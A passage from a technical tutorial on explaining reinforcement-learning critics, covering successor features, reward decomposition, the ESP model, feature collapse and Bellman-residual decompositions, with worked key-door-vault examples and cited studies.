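Successor features replace the visits to each state with forecasts of a few measurable quantities, called features. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed them so that an agent could reuse what it had learned when its rewards changed. They start from the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

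r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · u

Here φ(s, a) is the list of features and u is the list of weights. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of the features from that moment on:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · u

Suppose the agent walks from the key to the door to the vault, and the discount is 0.9. One feature counts gold bars and the other counts alarms. The door sets off one alarm, and the vault holds two bars. Each bar gives a reward of 5, and each alarm gives a reward of -2.

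| Feature | Expected discounted total from the key | Weight | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold bars | 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Alarms | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |

The key's value is 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3. If an alarm cost 4 instead, the value under the same policy would be 4.5.

Successor features obey the same recursion as values, with features in place of rewards, so any method that trains a critic can also learn ψ. With one feature for each state, ψ is the successor representation. Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent needs no more features than there are rewarded transitions. That many features are enough to compute values, but they can explain them poorly. For example, the table above doesn't show that the agent has to pass the key, because the key carries no reward. To see the route, an engineer must add features whose weight is zero.

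Like occupancies, successor features go out of date when the transitions change. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second list of weights that describes the transitions, so an agent can adjust both lists to a new task. When the new transitions differ from those the agent learned under, the adjusted prediction is exact only for the first step.

### Why matching the total is easy

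Assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features doesn't rule out any reward function, as Barreto and colleagues observe, because one of the features can be the reward itself. That feature then has a weight of 1, and its successor feature is the Q-value. This decomposition is exact, but it doesn't explain the Q-value because the Q-value is its only component.

With several features, the total still doesn't depend on which ones the engineer picks. Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace the features φ with Aφ. The successor features become Aψ. If the weights become (Aᵀ)⁻¹u, the value stays the same:

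(Aψ) · (Aᵀ)⁻¹u = ψ · u

In the example, the engineer could record the sum and the difference of bars and alarms instead of the two counts. Weights of 1.5 on the sum and 3.5 on the difference would then give the same rewards.

| Feature | Expected discounted total from the key | Weight | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars plus alarms | 2.52 | 1.5 | 3.78 |
| Bars minus alarms | 0.72 | 3.5 | 2.52 |

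The value is again 6.3, but every component has changed, and the negative contribution has disappeared even though the agent still sets off the alarm. The rewards and values give no reason to prefer either table. People prefer the first because they know what a gold bar and an alarm are. A component is therefore meaningful only if someone chose its feature and understood it before looking at the result.

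Given such features, ψ narrows down the agent's future more than a value does, because d independent features place d equations on a row of the occupancy table, while a value places only one. In the earlier example with a vault and a storeroom, features for being in each room would distinguish occupancies of 0.405 and 0.405 from occupancies of 0.486 and 0, even though both give the same value. Grimm and colleagues proved a similar result for models of single steps, showing that fewer models qualify with each additional independent function whose updates they must reproduce.

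### Building the prediction into the critic

An engineer can design a critic that has to calculate its output from predictions. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues did this in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for agents that see only images. One network turns the image into features, a second predicts the discounted sum of future features for each action, and a list of weights predicts the reward from the present features. The critic multiplies the predicted sums by these weights. In a small maze, the agent performed about as well as DQN over five runs.

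After training, Kulkarni and colleagues raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3. They updated only the reward weights, and the value at the start of the maze reached its new level. An ordinary critic has no separate reward weights to update, but the researchers had built this network to calculate value by multiplying successor features by reward weights. However, the network learned its own features by predicting rewards and reconstructing images, so nobody can say what a given feature stands for.

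Readable predictions also don't explain a critic's values if the critic doesn't use them. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to walk in many different styles. One critic estimates future reward, and a separate one predicts successor features such as how often each foot will touch the ground. The environment supplies the features, so their meaning is clear. The predictions describe how the robot will walk, but the first critic doesn't use them to estimate future reward.

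### Reward decomposition

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split the reward into kinds, such as penalties for using fuel and crashing and a bonus for landing, and learn a separate Q-value for each. The agent chooses actions by the sum of these Q-values. This is a case of successor features in which each feature is one kind of reward and every weight is 1.

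Like the entries of a belief map, the separate Q-values must all be based on the same next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier method, HRA, which bases each Q-value on the action that is best for its own kind of reward. In a small grid, the HRA agent stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. This happened because, after a step into the wall, the Q-value for gold was based on the agent fetching the gold, and the Q-value for treasure was based on it taking the treasure. Walking into the wall therefore appeared to lead to both rewards, while moving up would end the episode with only the treasure.

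These Q-values exposed the fault because they accurately reflected the agent's computation, even though they were badly wrong about its future. The agent chose its actions using their sum.

The remedy is to find the action with the highest total Q-value and use it to update every separate Q-value. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the Q-values are stored in a table, each one then converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. They also trained neural versions in the grid, where they could calculate the correct values. The deviation from those values fell to nearly zero with the shared action but remained large with HRA.

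Comparing two actions over many kinds of reward produces a long list of differences. To shorten it, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action is ahead by 6 on landing, 3 on fuel and 1 on angle, but behind by 5 on speed, the landing advantage alone is enough to explain the preference.

### The embedded self-prediction model

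Reward decomposition shows which kinds of reward an agent expects, but not the events that lead to them. Lin and colleagues wanted explanations in terms of events that people choose, such as the damage that each type of unit will do to each base in a strategy game. The reward need not be a weighted sum of such features. Their embedded self-prediction model, or ESP, therefore passes the predicted features through a second neural network, the combining function C:

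Q(s, a) = C( ψ(s, a) )

The predictions are about the agent's own future behaviour, which depends on its Q-values, which depend in turn on the predictions. Lin and colleagues handle this circularity with a variant of DQN. Each experience in the replay buffer includes the values of the features, φ, as well as the reward. For each experience it draws, the program does the following:

1. It uses older copies of both networks to find m, the action with the highest Q-value in s′.
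2. It moves ψ(s, a) towards φ(s, a) plus the discounted prediction of the older copy for s′ and m.
3. It moves C's output towards the reward plus the older copy's discounted Q-value for s′ and m, changing only the combining function.

The program refreshes the older copies at intervals or moves them gradually towards the current networks. The restriction in step 3 matters for explanation because it stops errors in the Q-value from reaching the prediction network. Otherwise, training could make an output labelled "pole angle" carry unrelated information that helps estimate the Q-value.

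Lin and colleagues proved that, in a version that uses tables, the policy becomes optimal and the predictions come as close as desired to that policy's real future. The proof requires that the older copies stay fixed long enough between updates and that the features be rich enough, which roughly means that two choices with the same predicted features must also have the same value.

They trained each agent ten times on three tasks. In cartpole and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, ESP's final scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of two DQN agents. The third task was Tug of War, a two-player game they built inside StarCraft II. With 17 features, ESP consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%. A DQN agent with the same layers but no training on the features consistently failed, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 numbers. With 131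 features, this DQN agent learned, but more slowly than ESP.

They measured the accuracy of the predictions by running the current policy many times from a set of test states and comparing the outcomes with the predictions. They plot the mean squared error over training and describe it as small by the end in every task. In cartpole, the error first rose sharply because an untrained agent drops the pole almost at once, which makes its future easy to predict. A small average error is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every feature in a particular explanation is accurate.

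### Sharing out a preference

To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, Lin and colleagues take the difference between the two sets of predictions and give each feature a share of the gap in Q-values. If the combining function were a weighted sum, each share would be the difference in that feature times its weight. In a neural network, the effect of a feature varies with the values of the others. Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves in a straight line from b's predictions to a's and averages the slope of C along the way:

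gᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂ψᵢ evaluated at ψ(s, b) + α[ ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b) ] dα

In practice they average over 30 points on the line. Each feature i's share is gᵢ times the difference in that feature. The shares add up to Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), which is the only requirement in their definition of a sound explanation.

Suppose C multiplies two features, which are 1 and 1 for action b and 3 and 2 for action a, so the Q-values are 1 and 6. Along the straight line the average slopes are 1.5 and 2, so the shares are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2. Changing the first feature all the way and then the second would instead give shares of 2 and 3. Both explanations are sound by the definition, but they rank the features differently. The straight line is a convention, and it may run through combinations of features that no action would produce. Integrated gradients is also covered by the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau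 and colleagues.

ESP allows a more direct test because the predictions are the combining function's only input. An engineer can change one prediction and read off the new Q-value. Explaining the Q-value in terms of the predictions is therefore faithful to the computation by construction, but the network that computes the predictions from the state is as opaque as any other neural network.

In one cartpole example, the cart was near the right-hand end of its track and the agent pushed left. The explanation gave the edge as the main reason. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the state, the agent again pushed left, this time towards the nearby edge, and the explanation cited the angle of the pole. They concluded that the agent had not learned how much the left edge mattered, presumably because it had rarely been there in training. An engineer could use the model to check whether the agent failed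 to predict leaving the track or predicted it but gave it too little weight. If the prediction was wrong, the model would not show how the network produced it.

In a Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had enough money to defend its bottom base but bought only one building and lost. The explanation showed that the agent expected more benefit from damaging the enemy in the top lane than from defending. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training. Its predictions seem to have reflected games against its old opponent rather than the new one.

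### Features that collapse

Lin and colleagues argue that hand-designed features are worth the effort. For agents that see images, researchers often have the network learn the features φ instead. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists the usual techniques, which include compressing and reconstructing the input and predicting the network's future internal states.

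Learning φ and ψ together can fail completely. The standard loss is the squared difference between ψ(s, a) and its target, φ + γψ(s′, a′). In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove that this loss is zero whenever both outputs are constant and φ = (1 − γ)ψ. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a network could output 1 for every feature and 10 for every successor feature in every state. Its predictions would match their targets exactly but contain no information about where the agent was going. When Chua and colleagues trained an agent with this loss in a two-room grid, the successor features of different states became nearly identical.

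The reconstruction loss of Kulkarni and colleagues guards against this, because constant features can't reproduce a changing image. Chua and colleagues instead drop the standard loss. They train ψ so that ψ · u follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, and train u so that φ · u predicts the reward. Constant features satisfy neither condition when rewards vary. The reward error changes only u. If it also changed the features, it could push them all towards zero where rewards are rare. In mazes and simulated robots, over five runs each, their agents learned at least as well as agents with extra losses for reconstruction or for keeping features distinct.

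Chua and colleagues say that their method produces true successor features, but their proof sketch shows a weaker result: each training step follows the standard loss only in the direction of u. In the example with bars and alarms, successor features of 1.62 and 0.9 give a value of 6.3, and so do 3.62 and 5.9. The Q-learning loss is the same for both pairs, although the second includes almost six expected alarms, so the loss does not determine which pair the network learns.

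The network might still learn something close to successor features. To look for evidence of this, Chua and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the exact successor representation of a grid from the learned ψ, which it did with consistently low error. For a fixed policy, however, the successor representation depends only on the agent's position, so a flexible decoder could reconstruct it from anything that reveals that position. A stricter test would run the policy, add up the network's own discounted features and compare the total with ψ.

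Later work has found milder forms of collapse. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features by predicting the next state's features from the current features and the action. They prevented total collapse with two common safeguards, a slowly changing target and no gradients through that target, but the features of different states still grew more alike. A small penalty fixed this by pushing the average of φφᵀ towards the identity matrix, which keeps the features from duplicating one another.

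Features that survive may still be unreadable. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) distinguishes losing information from mixing it. When information is mixed, the features together retain all of it, but each feature depends on several properties of the world. Rotating the whole list of features can mix them all without losing anything. The penalty used by Jajoo and colleagues has the same value before and after a rotation R, because RIRᵀ = I, so it can't favour a version in which one feature counts bars and another counts alarms.

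### An exact decomposition of linear critics

One kind of ordinary critic, the linear critic, has an exact decomposition even though nobody designed it to. Let φ(s) be its fixed features and w its weights, so that V(s) = φ(s) · w. TD learning comes to rest when its average update over the training data is zero:

E[ φ(s) ( r + γφ(s′) · w − φ(s) · w ) ] = 0

Write A for the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, B for the average of φ(s)φ(s′)ᵀ, and b for the average of φ(s)r. The condition becomes b + γBw − Aw = 0. If none of the features is redundant, A has an inverse, and

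w = A⁻¹b + γA⁻¹Bw

Both terms are solutions to regression problems. The list u = A⁻¹b contains the weights that best predict the reward from the present features, and F = A⁻¹B is the matrix that best predicts the next features, so that φ(s)ᵀF ≈ φ(s′)ᵀ. Therefore

w = u + γFw, and so w = (I − γF)⁻¹u

Putting this into the formula for the value gives

V(s) = [ φ(s)ᵀ + γφ(s)ᵀF + γ²φ(s)ᵀF² + … ] u

The bracket adds up the present features, the predicted next features, those predicted for the step after, and so on. This sum is a forecast of the successor features, and multiplying it by the reward weights gives exactly the critic's output. The series converges if states appear in the data in the same proportions as under the policy that the critic evaluates. With other data it may diverge, and in that case the inverse is not a forecast, even if it exists.

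Ronald Parr and colleagues published this equivalence in 2008, and Richard Sutton and colleagues obtained a closely related result for planning with linear models that year. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) restates the equivalence as a theorem about state-action pairs.

Suppose a critic has one feature for the key and another shared by the door and the vault, and the only reward is 10 at the vault. The shared feature is active at two steps of each episode, so its average reward is 5. Half the time it is active again at the next step; otherwise the episode ends. The regressions therefore give u = (0, 5), and F has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). The weight of the shared feature is 5 / (1 − 0.45) = 9.09, and the weight of the key is 0.9 × 9.09 = 8.18.

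From the key, the forecast for the shared feature is 0.9 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.64. Multiplying it by 5 gives the critic's full value of 8.18. The real discounted number of steps at the door and the vault is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the key's real value is 8.1. The decomposition matches the critic exactly but differs slightly from the real values because it describes the training data as represented by two coarse features.

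Determining u and F requires the training data. The weights alone aren't enough, because setting F to zero and u to w satisfies the same equation. The critic stores only w, so it doesn't use F to calculate its values.

The forecast matches the real future if the expected next features are a linear function of the present ones. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, connect this to zero Bellman error, which means that an exact update of any linear critic gives another linear critic. They proved that, when the features can express the reward, the Bellman error is zero if and only if the transition probabilities are linear in the features. According to *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a small Bellman error makes the expected next features close to linear for policies with a little added randomness.

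### Checking the last layer of a deep critic

Many deep critics end in a linear layer, so the same equation could hold for them. The features would be the activities of the last hidden units, plus a constant 1 for the bias. An engineer could record these features for each training experience and for the next state and action. They could then fit u and F by regression and compare the values given by (I − γF)⁻¹u with the critic's own.

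A quicker check uses the TD error δ, which is the target of an update minus the current estimate. The definitions of u and F give

u + γFw − w = A⁻¹ E[ φ(s)δ ]

The decomposition is exact if the average of φ(s)δ is zero for every hidden unit. With a squared loss and targets from the current network, this means the last layer's average update is zero. The earlier layers need not have converged.

A real critic may fail the check for several reasons. Training usually stops before the last layer has settled, and the earlier layers keep changing the features it depends on. The targets often come from an older copy of the network. The replay buffer's contents also change, so the final weights may reflect experiences that are no longer in it. If some hidden units are redundant, A has no inverse and many matrices F fit equally well.

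The choice of loss can change the estimate even after full convergence. Suppose an outcome is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Under a squared loss, the estimate settles at the average, 1. A Huber loss with a threshold of 1 caps the gradient from the rare large error at 1, so the estimate settles at about 0.11, which regressions on the actual rewards would not reproduce.

Acharjee and Ravindran built an agent from their theorem, but it departs from the theorem in several of these ways. It uses the Huber loss, sums rewards over several steps and takes the lower of two critics' estimates. It also predicts features of the next state alone, not of the next state and action, and passes its features through a non-linear value network. Acharjee and Ravindran acknowledge that their changes to the feature predictions break the linear relationship.

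If a critic passed the check, its values would decompose exactly into the predicted activity of its hidden units. But those units are unlabelled, and any invertible mixture of them would give the same values. To make the decomposition readable, an engineer would have to replace the units with features that people understand, and those features may neither predict one another linearly nor add up to the critic's output.

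## What a fit to a frozen critic converges to

An engineer with a finished critic but no training log can still run the trained policy and learn how often it visits each state. A belief map started midway through training eventually matches the critic because both tables keep receiving the same updates. Once the critic is frozen, only the map changes, and its limit depends on what the engineer fits it to.

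### Occupancies learned from the trained policy

The simplest fit uses the TD rule for occupancies, which depends on the states the agent visits but not on the critic's values. If every state keeps appearing in the data and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the table converges to M, the policy's true occupancies. As Wiltzer and colleagues observe, the policy's transition probabilities completely determine M. Two agents with the same policy would get the same table even if their critics disagreed about every state.

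Multiplying M by the rewards gives the policy's true value, which need not be the critic's value, V̂. The Bellman residual measures how far each of the critic's estimates is from the reward there plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

e = V̂ − r − γPV̂

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V̂ = r + e. Multiplying both sides by M = (I − γP)⁻¹ then gives

V̂ = M(r + e) = Mr + Me

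This holds for any list of values, however the critic produced them. The fit explains the term Mr but not the term Me. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalent result for state-action pairs, that the error in a Q-value is the sum of the residuals at all future pairs, weighted by expected discounted visits. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) calls r + e the reward implied by the critic, because the critic's values would be exactly right if the environment gave that reward.

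Suppose a critic assigns a value of 10.8 to the key, 12 to the door and 10 to the vault. As before, the only reward is 10 at the vault and the discount is 0.9.

| State | Critic's value | Explained (Mr) | Residual (e) | Unexplained (Me) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 10.8 | 8.1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Door | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Vault | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The door's residual is 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. The key has no residual because its value is 0.9 times the door's value of 12, so its estimate is too high only because the door's is. The agent reaches the door one step after the key, so the door's residual contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the key's value.

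Suppose a different critic has learned the correct values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and the designer then cuts the vault's reward to 0. The occupancies stay the same, but every reward is now 0, so the fit explains none of the critic's values. The vault has a residual of 10 and the other states have none. All of the key's value comes from the vault's residual, since 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The implied reward is the old reward function.

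### What a residual can mean

The first critic's residual of 3 looks like a reward for reaching the door, and in the algebra it acts as one. It would be natural to conclude that the agent values the door for itself. But at least four different histories could have produced the same three values:

- In training, opening the door paid a bonus of 3, which the designer later removed.
- The door has three exits, all leading to the vault. The critic's estimates for them are 7, 8 and 12, and Q-learning takes the highest, although each exit is really worth 9.
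- The critic is a neural network, and the door looks like another door that leads to something better.
- In training, the door led to a treasury worth 13.33, so its value was 0.9 × 13.33 = 12. The designer has since rerouted it to the vault.

Only the first history contains a reward at the door. In the last, the critic learned to value the door entirely for what lay behind it. All four histories leave the same residuals, so an engineer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the training rewards, an earlier version of the environment, or the critic's values for states that resemble the door.

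*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, by Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), shows how values can leak between similar states. In one test, an agent wandered at random through two rooms separated by a wall, with a reward only in the lower room. The upper room's true value was zero. A network trained by TD overestimated it far from the wall, whereas a network trained on complete returns erred mostly near the wall. Positions on either side of a wall have similar coordinates, so a network tends to give them similar values, and bootstrapping then spreads the error further into the room.

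Penedones and colleagues also solve a simplified case, a line of states numbered from 0 with no rewards, where the network wrongly fixes the value of state 0. If that value is 10, the discount is 0.9, and the agent moves away from state 0 with probability 0.4 at every later state, their formula gives values of 10, 7.3, 5.4 and so on. With a discount of 0.99, the values fall much more slowly, from 10 to 9.6 and then 9.1. By the definition of e, the residual of their solution is zero everywhere except at state 0, where it is about 3.4 for the lower discount. An error at one state can therefore cause false values across the whole region next to it.

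Too little training usually leaves negative residuals if the critic started at zero. In the belief-map example, the critic's values were 1.01, 2.25 and 7.5 immediately after the key's update in episode 3. The belief map accounted for all of the 1.01 and shows where that estimate came from. A fit to the frozen critic instead explains 8.1 and leaves −7.09 unexplained, because all three states have negative residuals. These two terms also add up to 1.01, and the −7.09 is the gap between the estimate and the true value.

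Van der Laan and Kallus list similar causes of badly scaled values: outdated rewards, data from another policy, too few rounds of training, and limits of the network or its optimiser. They tested a simple correction that uses a single curve to map each predicted value to a better one. In a simulation where the rewards had changed since training, fitting this curve to a small amount of recent data cut the mean squared error in the values by about 37%. When they stopped training after four rounds, the correction cut it by about 22%. These gains show that a large part of such errors can come from bad scaling, but the correction works without identifying the cause.

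*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) treats implied rewards as goals. It infers a reward function from demonstrations by learning a critic, computing Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for each recorded step, clipping and rescaling the results, and training a reward network to predict them. This is reasonable if the critic is accurate, but any overestimate or leaked value in the critic becomes part of the inferred reward.

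### Small residuals can add up

Fujimoto and colleagues warn against judging a critic by the size of its residuals. If the discount is 0.99, the process never ends and every value is 100 too high, the residual in each state is only 1, because most of the error appears on both sides of the Bellman equation and cancels. Errors of the same size with random signs would produce residuals averaging about 100 in magnitude. Each row of M sums to 100, so in the first case the residuals of 1 add up to the full error of 100. An engineer who wants to know how much of a value is unexplained should therefore look at the product Me rather than at e.

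A critic can also have residuals on steps missing from the data. If an engineer had recorded only the step from key to door, the first critic would have a residual of 0 on that data, although the key's value is 2.7 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in deep critics for simulated robots, where the environment and policy were deterministic and they could calculate residuals exactly. They compared two ways to evaluate a fixed policy from recorded data. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the equation to make the residuals small. Fitted Q evaluation moves only the current estimate, towards a target from an older copy of the network.

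The contrast was largest when the data came from a noisy version of the policy. For the humanoid robot at the highest noise level, the results were:

| Method | Mean squared residual | Average error, relative to the average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 484 | 10% |

The noisy data did not include many of the actions the policy would take next. Bellman residual minimisation could change its estimates for those actions until the residuals in the data almost vanished, while errors remained outside the data. This is consistent with V̂ = M(r + e), which includes the residuals at every state the policy will visit. To use the identity, an engineer has to collect data with the same policy that the occupancies describe.

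### Why single transitions are not enough

The residual at a state depends on the average value of the next state, but each recorded step contains only one next state. If the door leads to the vault with probability 0.9 and to a storeroom worth 2 with probability 0.1, its true value is 8.28. A critic that outputs 8.28 there has a residual of 0, but the residual computed from a single step is 8.28 − 9 = −0.72 when the step leads to the vault and 8.28 − 1.8 = 6.48 when it leads to the storeroom.

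These errors average out to 0, but their squares average 4.67. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general formula:

average squared TD error = e² + γ² × variance of V̂(s′)

The second term is zero only if the next state's value is certain. Here it is 0.81 × 5.76 = 4.67, so a perfect critic would appear to have large residuals. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), nobody can estimate the squared residual from recorded data without further assumptions. Leemon Baird's 1995 remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same starting point and multiply the two errors, which requires a simulator that the engineer can reset.

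Signed residuals are easier to estimate. After 100 visits to the door, the average single-step error would typically be within about 0.2 of the true residual. But an agent that sees camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice. The engineer would then have to train another model to estimate the average next value from similar states, and that model's errors would look like residuals of the critic.

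The engineer can find the total unexplained value without any of this by running the policy from the key many times, averaging the discounted rewards and subtracting the result from the critic's value. To divide the total by region, the engineer can use the same runs, adding up the discounted single-step errors at all the states inside a region for each run and averaging these sums over the runs. In the chain, the region containing only the door would receive 2.7. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) also relies on the fact that single transitions are enough to estimate an average of signed residuals, for any choice of weights, because nothing inside the average is squared.

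Larger regions give more precise averages but can hide errors with opposite signs. Van der Laan and Kallus accept this trade-off. They group states by the critic's predicted value and require only that the implied reward match the real reward on average within each group. They tested the method on frozen neural Q-functions for a simulated hopping robot, using eleven policies and 20 random splits of the data. Their preferred correction reduced the errors of these group averages to 77–79% of their original size, depending on the estimator, but the mean squared residual hardly changed. This suggests that most of the residual came from differences between situations with similar predicted values, which a correction based on the value alone cannot remove.

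### Forcing the visits to add up

Adding a penalty that forces the table's total to equal the critic's value can make the table report visits that no policy could produce. In the chain, only the vault has a reward, so raising the key's total from 8.1 to the critic's 10.8 requires raising its entry for the vault from 0.81 to 1.08. That is 0.27 more than any policy could achieve, because the agent visits the vault at most once, at least two steps after the key, which limits the occupancy to 0.9² = 0.81.

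The usual safeguards would not catch them. If the agent stays forever in an end state, the true row has 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29 visits, which sum to 10. The forced row could have 1, 0.9, 1.08 and 7.02. These entries are also positive and sum to 10, so a network designed to output valid probabilities could produce them.

Where the invented visits go depends on the rewards, not on where the critic went wrong. Let m be the true row for a state, and let g be the gap between the critic's value and m · r. A standard least-squares calculation, not taken from any study of critics, shows that the closest row with the right total is

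h = m + g r / (r · r)

The fit adds invented visits to each state in proportion to its reward. Suppose the chain's environment also has a storeroom with a reward of 2 that the agent never enters. Closing the gap of 2.7 then adds 0.26 visits to the vault, 0.05 to the storeroom, and none to the door, where the residual is. If the storeroom's reward were −2, its entry would be −0.05. A weaker penalty closes only part of the gap, so the table matches neither the policy's future visits nor the critic's total.

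The distortion can become very large when rewards have fallen since training. If the vault's reward drops from 10 to 0.1 and the critic still values the key at 8.1, the forced row needs 81 visits to the vault. If the reward drops to 0, no number of visits can produce a value of 8.1.

A short derivation shows that forcing agreement never removes the residual. True occupancies satisfy M = I + γPM. For a forced table H with Hr = V̂, let D = H − I − γPH be the amount by which H breaks this rule. Then

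Dr = Hr − r − γPHr = V̂ − r − γPV̂ = e

The table's internal errors, multiplied by the rewards, equal the critic's residuals. In the chain, the forced row for the door has 1.2 visits to the vault, but the vault's row implies only 0.9. The difference of 0.3 visits, multiplied by the vault's reward of 10, is the door's residual of 3. An engineer can find invented visits by checking the rows against one another.

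The closest published procedure is P-learning, by Letcher and colleagues. It avoids the problem of single transitions by drawing both next states from the fitted model, which takes almost no compute. But Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that the tabular version can return a "pseudo-world model", which satisfies the Bellman equation with weights that are not valid probabilities.

The first critic would cause this. A value of 12 at the door requires the next state to be worth 13.33 on average, but no state is worth more than 12. If P-learning started from the true transitions, it would give weights of about 0.10 for the key, 0.11 for the door and 1.09 for the vault, for a total of 1.30. Letcher and colleagues offer a variant that allows only valid probabilities. Its best fit would have the door always lead back to itself, because the door has the highest value of the three states. In that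 model the agent never reaches the vault from the door, so the real rewards would explain none of the door's value.

### Successor features on the critic's last layer

If a deep critic ends in a linear layer with weights w, an engineer could freeze the activities of the last hidden layer, φ, fit weights u that predict the reward from them, and learn their successor features ψ from the policy's transitions. If the predictor is flexible enough, ψ converges to the true successor features, Mφ. The decomposition then adds up to Mφu, which is the policy's true value under the fitted reward φu instead of the real one. Let Δ_r = r − φu be the part of the reward that the features can't express. Substituting r = φu + Δ_r into the earlier identity gives

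V̂ − ψu = M(e + Δ_r)

The gap therefore includes the critic's residuals and the errors of the reward fit. For a linear critic that has converged by TD, Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, divide the residual itself into two parts. With the sign used here, their result is

e = −Δ_r − γΔ_φ w

where Δ_φ is the expected next features minus the best linear prediction of them from the present features. Combining the two equations gives V̂ − ψu = −γMΔ_φ w. The reward errors cancel, and the gap comes entirely from features that fail to predict their own next values linearly. If they succeed, ψu equals the critic's value, as Parr and colleagues prove, but it still explains that value with the fitted reward.

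The linear critic with one feature for the key and another shared by the door and the vault shows how much can cancel. It values the key at 8.18 and the other two states at 9.09 each.

| Source of error | Door | Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fit (Δ_r) | −5 | 5 |
| Feature prediction (γΔ_φ w) | 4.09 | −4.09 |
| Residual (e) | 0.91 | −0.91 |

The reward fit assigns 5 to both the door and the vault. The feature prediction gives each state a 50% chance of being followed by their shared feature, but that feature always follows the door and never follows the vault. The residuals are small only because the reward and prediction errors have opposite signs. Multiplying the key's true successor feature, 1.71, by 5 gives 8.55, which is neither the critic's value nor the real value of 8.1.

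Even a perfect critic can fail in this way. Parr and colleagues mention a critic whose only feature is the true value function. In the chain, that feature is 8.1, 9 and 10, its weight is 1, and every residual is zero. The best reward weight is about 0.41, which assigns the key a reward of 3.3, although the key has no reward. The key's successor feature is 24.3, so the decomposition gives the key a value of 9.85 instead of 8.1. Deep critics could have a milder version of this problem, because training a network to output values doesn't require its last layer to represent rewards separately.

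*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) trains the features, the successor features and a single list of output weights together, with separate losses for the rewards, the successor features and the Q-values. The Q-value loss would be redundant if the other two losses reached zero. In practice they don't, and adding the Q-value loss improved performance. A frozen critic's features can't change to make rewards and future features easier to predict.

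*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proves that comparing residuals cannot identify better features for Q-functions built from successor features. Averaged over either of two families of random rewards, the size of the residuals depends only on how many independent features there are.

### How the choice of data changes the target

| Fit | Data used | Limit | Target matched |
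|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancies alone | The policy's transitions | M, with total Mr | The real future |
| Occupancies forced to match the critic | Transitions, rewards and the critic's values | M plus invented visits | None; it is only consistent with the critic |
| Successor features on the critic's last layer | Transitions, rewards and the critic's features | Mφ, with total Mφu | The real future of the features, but not necessarily the real rewards |

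The first row applies when the transitions come from running the trained policy in the real environment. If they come from the stored training episodes, the fit moves towards the training record instead. In the earlier example of a critic trained on ten unrepresentative episodes, a fit to the real transitions overshoots the key's value of 4.86 by 2.592, entirely because of a residual of −2.88 at the door. A fit to the stored episodes gives exactly 4.86, with no residual anywhere. The critic is the same in both cases, so a residual measures a mismatch between a critic and a particular set of transitions, and anyone who reports a residual has to specify which transitions they used.

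## Studies that decomposed trained agents afterwards

Expected visits learned from a trained agent's policy do not depend on what its critic learned, so a post hoc explanation of the critic has to use the critic's own values somewhere. Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, used those values in the training target. Other researchers have retrained the agent, learned the probabilities of future events, or run the policy in a simulator.

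### One critic for each type of next transition

Tsuchiya and colleagues sort the transitions that could come next into a few types that matter to the user. For each type they train an extra network, a state-wise critic, using only stored experiences of that type. Its loss is

( r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a) )²

where Q̂ is the agent's own critic and Qₖ is the state-wise critic for type k.

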